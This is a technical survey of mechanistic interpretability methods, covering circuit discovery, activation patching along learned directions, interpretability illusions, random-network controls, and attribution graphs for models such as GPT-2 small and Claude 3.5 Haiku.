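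These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By that layer, the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The test therefore shows that the last layers read the answer the same way for rare and common words, but it is weak evidence about how earlier layers found it.

The study did find one difference in processing, though its cause is unknown. Converting the residual stream into logits after each layer showed that the models reached their final answer later for rare words (78–90% of their depth) than for common words (61–72%).

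### Why keeping all outgoing edges inflates accuracy

A researcher can evaluate a circuit by keeping only its selected edges, or by keeping every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues say most studies use the second method, which they call source-level evaluation.

The difference is large because a head's output can reach every later component. If the circuit contains one edge from that head, the stricter method sends the head's clean signal to one later component, while source-level evaluation sends it to all of them. In Pythia-1.4B, the shared core (the edges found in all five conditions) had an accuracy of 12% under the stricter method and about 97% under source-level evaluation, an increase of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the shared core's accuracy increased by 22 points. Source-level evaluation has much less room to inflate the accuracy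 of a full circuit that already scores 88%.

Source-level evaluation also hides redundancy. If two circuits send signals from the same nodes along different edges, it restores the same connections in both and gives them the same score.

### A control with two different rules

The copying result would mean little if the tests could not detect a difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

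In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers ran the full comparison on these six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

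This shows that the tests can detect a large difference between mechanisms that also give different answers. Redundant circuits are harder to tell apart because they give the same answers. If a model had two entirely separate circuits for copying, each would probably work on every frequency band, so the transfer test would show no difference between them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the models have several independent pathways. Testing this would require ablating several circuits in the same model.

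They repeated the transfer test on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Edges specific to one band again gave 94–99% as much benefit on other bands as on their own, and edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were larger and transferred better in the copying task but not in the agreement task, so this pattern is probably not a general effect of word frequency.

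The evidence so far covers only one model family, two simple tasks and three samples per condition. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the prompt at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and the test could not detect it. A second search method, EAP-IG, also showed no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band, but its circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy.

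### Changing the wording of the task

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the sentence pattern. Other studies change the pattern, which may give the model a different problem to solve.

In an early example, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) added "Mary was happy" to an IOI sentence so that both names occurred twice. Discarding the repeated name no longer identifies the right one, but GPT-2 small still preferred the right name, with a logit difference of 2.12. The original IOI circuit had a larger difference, 2.72. When the right name occurred three times, the model's logit difference fell to 1.23, while the circuit's rose to 3.17.

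The circuit did better because the ablation let only the second "John" reach the heads that detect repeated names, so the circuit could hardly suppress any other name. Nainani and colleagues confirmed that the full model does not work this way. A circuit can therefore transfer well to new prompts for reasons unrelated to how the model handles them. New searches on the altered sentences found circuits that reused every node of the original, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%.

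Name order also affects the circuits. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which builds circuits from learned features instead of whole heads, found subtle differences between the circuits for sentences that begin "John and Mary" and those that begin "Mary and John". In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fall into families by prompt format. Bayat Makou and colleagues, summarizing this work, add that a name mover head can keep its role while carrying entirely different signals on different templates. Two circuits that share a head may therefore compute the answer differently.

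Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, and the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Random noise probably doesn't explain this, because it would have reduced the overlap within groups too. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that finding one comprehensive circuit may be impossible when people can phrase a task in countless ways. Low overlap alone doesn't establish this, as the copying study shows. Testing each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would make the case stronger.

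### Circuits that serve several tasks

A circuit can also be very consistent without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and knowledge questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes selected for at least half of its prompts.

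The study measured reuse as the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. It measured specificity by comparing the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Type of node | Median reuse across prompts | Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
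| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

When the nodes were attention heads and MLPs, ablating another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as ablating its own. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Zeroing entire MLPs is likely to hurt almost any task, so part of this result comes from using such large nodes. Neurons were far more specific to each task, but few recurred from prompt to prompt. Learned features in one Gemma model behaved much like neurons.

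The circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%, but EAP-IG circuits overlapped by only 23% with those from a second method, RelP, on the same task. The amount of overlap is therefore weak evidence of whether two circuits use the same algorithm.

### One mechanism described twice, or two rivals

Two circuits describe the same mechanism if the edges they don't share are interchangeable parts of one computation. The copying circuits seem to meet this condition, since they share the heads that find and copy the target, and their other edges do not favour particular inputs.

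Two circuits conflict if they imply incompatible accounts of how the intact model gets its answer. For example, copying the right name and counting how often each name occurs are conflicting explanations of indirect object identification (IOI), even if the circuits share many edges. Different circuits can both be correct if both contribute to the answer in the intact model.

To choose between rival explanations, a researcher needs an input or intervention for which the explanations predict different results. In the altered IOI sentences, a model that solved IOI only by suppressing the more frequent name would have no preference when both names occur twice, and would prefer the wrong name when the right one occurs three times. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in both cases, so it cannot rely on name frequency alone. Frequency could still contribute, because the model's preference weakened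 as the right name occurred more often.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare mechanisms without first describing them. Their method, Congruity, compares two models as follows:

1. Create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact.
2. Check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model.
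3. Repeat this many times for both models and calculate the share *p* of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer.

The score is 1 − |2*p* − 1|. It is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer half the time, in which case the representations do not distinguish the two models.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on six hand-built algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Models that sorted the list in different ways averaged 0.43, while a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. On IOI, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

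A researcher could apply the same idea to two circuits in one model by treating each isolated circuit as a separate model. But the first step requires knowing which components are outside the mechanism. If the model also uses a redundant partner of the known circuit, changing that partner alters the mechanism the test is supposed to preserve. A high score also would not show which of the two circuits the model uses.

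### Keeping the edges that recur

Another way to handle unstable circuits is to combine many of them. In the copying study, keeping the edges that appeared in most of the repeated runs raised accuracy by about 5 points. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also found that a majority vote over 1,000 subsamples did better than a single run.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and varies the rule for discarding edges. It takes one graph of estimated effects between learned features, prunes it with several combinations of thresholds, and records how often each edge survives. The consensus circuit contains the edges that survive every time. The combinations must not simply run from looser to stricter, because the consensus would then be identical to the result of the strictest one.

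In two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the consensus was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once. Patching its nodes had 57% as much effect as patching every node in that larger set, compared with 20% for an equal number of random nodes. The consensus therefore keeps many important components, but the correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. All the versions also come from the same graph, so an error in the original estimates can persist at every threshold.

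Edges that do not recur may matter too. Parekh's blog post about the method, *The Parliament in the Model*, suggests that unstable edges may mark redundant pathways. Consensus methods can discard such pathways entirely. If any one of three edges is enough and each of five searches picks one at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the three appears in a majority of the circuits. The combined circuit would then lack an essential step that every individual circuit had.

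An edge can be stable even if the model doesn't use it. In Li and Subramani's Boolean logic task, the same heads and MLPs recurred across prompts, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating random components of the same kinds.

A search can even return an idle backup on every run. In the earlier example, route B contributes only if route A is ablated. If ACDC tests A first, it discards A because B compensates, and then has to keep B. Repeating the search in the same order on new prompts would return B every time, although only A contributes in the intact model. Testing the routes in random order would return each one about half the time, which would show that they are substitutes but not which one is idle.

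## Interventions that can activate a route the model does not use

A circuit search can repeatedly return an idle backup because its ablations disable the route the model normally uses. An intervention can also activate a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, and the output may still change exactly as the researcher predicted.

An intervention is most likely to activate a route the model does not use when an optimiser chooses what to change, for example when researchers learn a direction to patch within a component or a mask over the model's edges.

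### Patching along a direction

The patching experiments described so far copy a component's whole vector. A vector usually carries several pieces of information, so researchers often try to isolate one of them by patching a single direction, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If *a* and *b* are a component's vectors on two inputs and *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

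*b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*.

It has the first input's value along *v* and the second input's values in every perpendicular direction.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space along which patching changes the output in the intended way. DAS can return any direction that has this effect, including one that works by activating a route the model does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

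### A network with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that returns the number it receives. It has three hidden neurons:

- Neuron 1 copies the input, but the output ignores it. It is disconnected.
- Neuron 2 is 0 on every input, but the output would add twice its value. It is dormant.
- Neuron 3 copies the input, and the output adds its value once.

Only neuron 3 carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5:

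| Copied from the run on 5 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the sum of neurons 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch raises the sum of neurons 1 and 2 from 1 to 5 but must leave their difference at 1, so neuron 1 becomes 3 and neuron 2 becomes 2. Neuron 2 never takes this value on ordinary inputs, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

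Copying neurons 1 and 2 in full shows that they contribute nothing to the output. But when only their sum is patched, it seems, judging by the output, to carry the signal as well as neuron 3 does. The patch has this effect because neuron 1 differs between the inputs and neuron 2 can affect the output, although neither neuron does both.

### The same effect in GPT-2 small

In the IOI circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the two groups of heads.

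Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for the position signal in this MLP's hidden neurons. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names and measured how much the logit difference fell. A fall of 100% means the two names have equal logits on average, and a negative value means the difference in favor of the right name grew. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal to the name movers.

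| Patched at the last word | MLP 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, even though that part has no effect by itself. The three-neuron example shows the same pattern.

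An MLP can have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden layer cannot affect the output.

The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording, so memorised prompts did not cause the result. It also did not depend on anything the MLP had learned. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the direction in the real MLP had.

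They therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The MLP reads the signal from the residual stream, so some of its hidden directions vary with the signal, and the MLP can write in the direction that the later component reads. If they are right, a researcher who tests the MLPs along a route one by one could find a working direction in each, even if the model uses none of these MLPs for the task.

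The problem also arises with factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model replace one fact with another, for instance placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. They also showed that ROME, a method that edits a fact through a small change to an MLP's weights, closely resembles this kind of intervention in many layers. This could explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact before the edit.

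### Checking for a dormant route

Their experiments suggest three checks for a learned direction:

1. Patch the whole component. If this has little effect, the direction may depend on a route that is normally idle.
2. Remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. A similar effect is evidence against the illusion.
3. Compare how much ordinary inputs vary along the two parts. In an illusion, they vary mainly along the disconnected part and hardly at all along the part that affects the output.

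Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier components write at a position passes through it. The direction they found there kept most of its effect in the second check. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

### Is the effect an illusion?

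*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these effects illusions. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper it replies to (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

One objection is that the second check can reject a correct direction. In the three-neuron network, the output is the sum of the neurons weighted by (0, 2, 1). The part of the neuron 3 direction that lies along these weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so neuron 3 fails the check even though it carries the whole signal.

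However, this result depends on scale. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, but the remaining part is shorter than that. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the failure worse, but in this calculation it does the opposite.

Rescaling does not make the check useful in this network, though, because the network has only one output. Every direction that affects that output leaves the same remaining part, so the sum of neurons 1 and 2 now passes too. The check is more informative for an MLP, which has hundreds of outputs. The result for the whole MLP, −8%, does not depend on this check.

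Wu and colleagues point out that the patch in MLP 8 made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, since DAS reached about 85% in their study of another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer. This is a good reason to measure the logit difference here rather than how often the answer changes.

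A deeper disagreement is about how to describe a network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can choose axes for the hidden layer of their example so that the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal. Similarly, MLP 8 could contain two directions that both carry the position of the names but cancel each other out. Patching only one would then stop them from cancelling, and the effect would reveal something real about the model.

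Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same effect appears with random weights, and because it would require strong signals that cancel almost exactly to be common. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

On either view, a researcher would be wrong to list MLP 8 as the source of the position signal in the circuit the model uses. If two signals cancel, they add nothing to the answer in the intact model. Latent structure can still show what someone could make the model do by changing its activations.

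### How the training objective inflates an effect

Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching each perpendicular part of a vector separately has effects that add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

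For example, suppose a change of input moves a vector by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit in either coordinate. Patching the whole vector raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway in angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by about 1.21, because the patch also adds 0.35 to the second coordinate, which the input did not change. Patching along the perpendicular direction lowers the output by 0.21. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, patching the whole vector would do nothing, but patching along (1, 1) would still raise the output by 0.5, which is the same problem as in the three-neuron example.

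An objective that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. DAS often uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the target answer rises. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the consequences in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last vector before the output, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input.

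Distributed alignment search (DAS) trained with a cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than replacing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When DAS was instead trained to match the effect of replacing the input, its median effect was within 3% of that target.

They then tested 18,221 places inside six smaller models, each place being one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-vector patching at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge whether a film review was positive. Patching the whole vector at the review's verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the review, but patching the learned direction had 86%.

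At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

Much of the excess over whole-vector patching depends on changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze later attention patterns at their pre-patch values, 58% of the total excess disappeared. Patching a learned direction can make a later head attend to a word it would otherwise have largely ignored.

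The choice of objective can also distort comparisons between methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-vector patching. This scoring favours methods that maximise the effect, even if they are no better at finding what the model uses.

### Whole-vector patching as a baseline

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside a baseline that involves no training:

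1. Patch the whole vector at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever shows the larger contribution.
2. Divide the learned effect by this baseline. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected.
3. If the baseline is not clearly above 0, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses this place.

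They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed.

This test is easy to run and would have flagged the direction in MLP 8. But a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector and still be the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. Matching the whole vector's effect doesn't show that a direction is right either, because a researcher can train the direction to match it.

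A baseline of 0 does not prove that a component is unused either. Later components may compensate for the patch, or the effect may require changes in several places at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their baseline misses effects that depend on three or more parts of the sentence together. The baseline is therefore better for showing that evidence for a route is weak than for ruling the route out, especially in a model with many backups.

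### How a learned mask can build a circuit

A mask over edges can create an effect in much the same way. For example, an untrained network meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones might sum three paths with random weights, 0.9*x*, −1.3*x* and 0.4*x*. These cancel, so the output is always 0. A mask that removes the second path leaves 1.3*x*, which has the right sign for every input. This circuit is sufficient for the task although the full network cannot do it, because the search created the circuit by removing the path that cancelled the other two.

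Large models offer far more choices of edges. One of the IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found has 1,158 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and there are about 2⁷²⁰⁰ ways to choose that many. If each of these circuits guessed at random on 1,000 prompts with two possible answers, about 2⁶²⁰⁰ would get every prompt right. This shows that the choice of edges can encode a lot of information about the task, even if the weights encode none. It doesn't estimate how many of the circuits actually work, because real circuits don't guess independently.

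Testing on new prompts would eliminate nearly all the circuits that were right by luck, but not the circuit in the three-path network, which follows a simple rule that works for every number. Such a test can show that a circuit has memorised its examples, but it can't show whether the search built the circuit.

Research since about 2019 has shown that learning a mask over an image classifier's random weights, without changing the weights, can produce a subnetwork that classifies images well. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP also learn masks over fixed weights, but those weights come from a trained model.

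The comparison with image classifiers is limited because those masks keep or remove individual weights, whereas an edge in GPT-2 small is a whole connection between components. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights but only 32,491 edges, so a search over edges has much less freedom to build something new. It would take experiments to find out how much freedom is enough to build an IOI circuit.

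The search objective probably matters too. If a mask is optimized only for the right answer, the search may remove parts of the model that oppose that answer, even if the model normally uses them. The three-edge IOI circuit may be an extreme case if it works only because ablation disables its head's normal attention.

### Testing against random networks

Running the same search on a network that has learned nothing can show how much the search contributes to the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this as a general test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

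Interpretability methods can produce similar errors. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier could to some extent predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model, with all its weights random. The paper also cites exhaustive searches of very small networks, which found several incompatible explanations even when the weights were random.

The proposed test applies the same method to the same architecture with randomised weights, to see whether the trained network's result is clearly better. For a learned mask, this would mean repeating the search on several randomised copies with the same prompts, ablation type and size limit. If the search found equally accurate circuits in those copies, the original circuit's accuracy would not be evidence that training had created that circuit.

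*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the test only for probing, which trains a classifier on a model's activations. The test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. This does not show which published circuits would pass. The direction in MLP 8 did badly in a closely related test because a direction in a random MLP had an even stronger effect.

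Some circuits have passed a weaker control. In the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues and in *CIRCUS*, the selected parts outperformed an equal number of random ones. These comparisons show that the search selects better parts of the trained model than chance would, but not how well it would have done in an untrained model.

The random-network test would be especially valuable for the many IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found. Their search combines a learned mask, zero ablation and an extra incentive to find unusual edges, and all three could help create circuits that the model doesn't use.

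A circuit that passed would still have cleared only what the paper calls "a very low bar". A fully random language model lacks even basic abilities, such as recognising a repeated name, so almost any learned circuit might do better. Randomising only one component, as Makelov and colleagues in effect did with the MLP, is a harder test.

The test also cannot distinguish an active circuit from an idle backup. Training produces both, so both could easily outperform anything in a random network. Whole-vector patching is more specific because it measures the effect of a particular place in the trained model, but the patch may activate a backup that is idle in the intact model.

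## Tracing contributions in the unmodified run

Ablation and patching change the run they are meant to explain, so backups can respond and idle routes can become active. Tracing methods record the model's internal values during an unmodified run on an ordinary input and calculate from them how much each part contributed to the output.

### Direct logit attribution

The simplest tracing method uses the fact that the final state of the residual stream is a sum. The last matrix contains one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the product of that vector and the final state. The logit difference therefore splits into one term per component. Leaving aside constant terms, it is the sum over all components *i* of

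(*o*(*i*) · *d*) / *S*,

where *o*(*i*) is the component's output at the last word, *d* is the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John", and *S* is the layer normalisation factor from the same run. This calculation is called direct logit attribution, and its terms are the direct effects that studies of self-repair compare before and after an ablation.

As an example, suppose the vectors have only two entries, *d* is (2, −1) and *S* is 1:

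| Component | Output | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | (0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Name mover head | (1.5, 0) | 3 |
| Negative name mover head | (−0.5, 1) | −2 |
| MLP | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Final state | (2, 2) | 2 |

The contributions add up exactly to the model's logit difference. Removing the name mover would not necessarily lower the difference by 3, because the negative head might then subtract less.

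Direct logit attribution measures only what each component adds directly to the logits, so it misses components that affect the answer through later ones. The heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small that influence the name movers could have a direct contribution of zero and still be essential. A direct contribution can also be unrelated to the task. If an MLP adds 1 to the logit for "Mary" in every sentence, it will appear to help whenever "Mary" is the right answer. Averaging over many sentences in which the names swap places removes this effect.

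### Following the signal backwards

A researcher can find the components behind a head's contribution by tracing where the head's inputs came from. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) did this for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using a single forward pass. The method requires no corrupted prompt, and self-repair cannot distort the result because no component is removed.

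ACC++, the method that Franco and colleagues present in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traces why each head attends where it does. A head scores how relevant position *s* is to position *d* by computing

*x*(*d*)ᵀ Ω *x*(*s*),

where *x*(*d*) and *x*(*s*) are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. The softmax function then converts the scores for all positions into shares of attention that add up to 1. Since each residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, the score also splits into contributions from earlier components. A standard decomposition of Ω splits it further, into separate directions through which a component can influence the head.

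The method works as follows:

1. Find the components that contribute directly to the answer, and take a head and the pair of positions it connects.
2. Treat each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate raises the head's share of attention on that pair.
4. Subtract the highest-scoring candidate from the head's input and recompute the share. Repeat until the share falls below a threshold.
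5. Record the subtracted signals as edges, and repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them.

The removal in step 4 affects only the calculation for one head. The rest of the model does not run again, so no backup can respond.

Measuring the share of attention instead of the raw score matters because positions compete for attention. If a head scores "Mary" at 2 and "John" at 0, with no other words, "Mary" receives 88% of the attention. Subtracting a signal that adds 2 to both scores leaves that share at 88%, while subtracting one that adds 2 only to "Mary" lowers it to 50%. An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation of the raw scores and returned many signals that, like the first, leave the share unchanged. For IOI in Google's Gemma-2 2B, its circuits averaged 7,086 edges, compared with 215 for ACC++.

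Tracing can list several components that do the same job. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with the same signal, which an automated process labelled "second item in a parallel pair". A name mover uses this signal to attend to "Kelly". Ablating one of the four heads might change little, but ACC++ reports all four.

The stopping rule in step 4 can still leave out redundant contributors. Suppose three identical signals each add 2 to the score for "Mary", "John" has a score of 3, and the threshold is 50%. The attention share for "Mary" falls from 95% to 73% after the first subtraction and to 27% after the second. ACC++ would stop there and omit the third signal, although it contributed as much as the other two. Its circuits therefore contain enough signals to explain the attention, but may not include every signal the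 model used.

Franco and colleagues also point out that ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, so a traced route ends when it reaches an MLP. Its edges explain where a head attends but not what it copies from there. Their automated labels passed a statistical check for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### Attribution graphs

MLPs are hard to trace because their neurons are non-linear and often respond to many unrelated concepts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to produce the same output from the same input while keeping only a few of its units active. These units, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

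*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) built on this idea with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts.

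That is too inaccurate for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues adapt the replacement model to each prompt. They hold its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values, and add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder missed. The adapted model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. However, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, they match because the error nodes correct every discrepancy, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

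With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is

edge = activation of the sending feature × weight from sender to receiver.

If a feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a second feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, just as the contributions in direct logit attribution add up to the logit difference. The attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which lowers the share of the behaviour the graph explains by around 20%. They also group similar features by hand.

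Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they change the features' values in the original model, often to the opposite of their normal values, and check whether other features and the output change as expected from the graph.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a two-step route, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and a shortcut that links Dallas to Austin directly.

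Interventions in the original model supported the view that it uses the two-step route. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

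The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but it gives little information about how much the shortcut contributes. A strong enough California signal could outweigh a shortcut that normally raises the logit for "Austin". Inhibiting the Dallas features doesn't separate the two routes, because both start from those features. A more direct test would inhibit the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their original values, and measure how far the logit for "Austin" falls.

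### Approximate and exact routes in addition

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the size of the sum and its last digit along separate routes. Some features estimate the size at different levels of precision, such as about 92. Others encode the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

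Inhibiting the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the pattern is not exact. Inhibiting the features for the numbers' approximate size disrupted the size estimate but not the last-digit route.

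These routes run in parallel but are not redundant. Each supplies information that the other lacks, so disrupting either one gives a wrong answer. In the Dallas example, by contrast, both routes lead to "Austin", so either might be enough. Showing that several routes in a graph are redundant therefore requires a further test.

### How much the interventions confirm

An intervention can succeed without providing independent evidence for a graph. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. They regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence because the method does not guarantee those changes. However, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect, so the size of an effect is weak evidence of how much a feature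 normally contributes.

They also hold attention patterns fixed during these interventions. This prevents later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere, which makes it easier to see what a feature contributed. But a successful intervention then does not show how the model would respond if its attention could change. Many interventions also push features to negative values, which never occur in an ordinary run, so some of the effects may come from routes the model doesn't normally use.

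Ameisen and colleagues often find several mechanisms contributing in parallel, so they do not require a mechanism to be necessary before including it in an explanation.

### What the graphs leave out

Holding attention patterns fixed hides a large part of some computations. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information passing from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not that a head attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly showed that the model copied the letter of the option it had marked as correct, but not how it had recognised that option as correct.

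Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing explanations of attention scores to the graphs. Each score depends on two positions, so they attribute it to interactions between pairs of features, one at each position. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of active features, and 100 at each position give 10,000 pairs for a single head.

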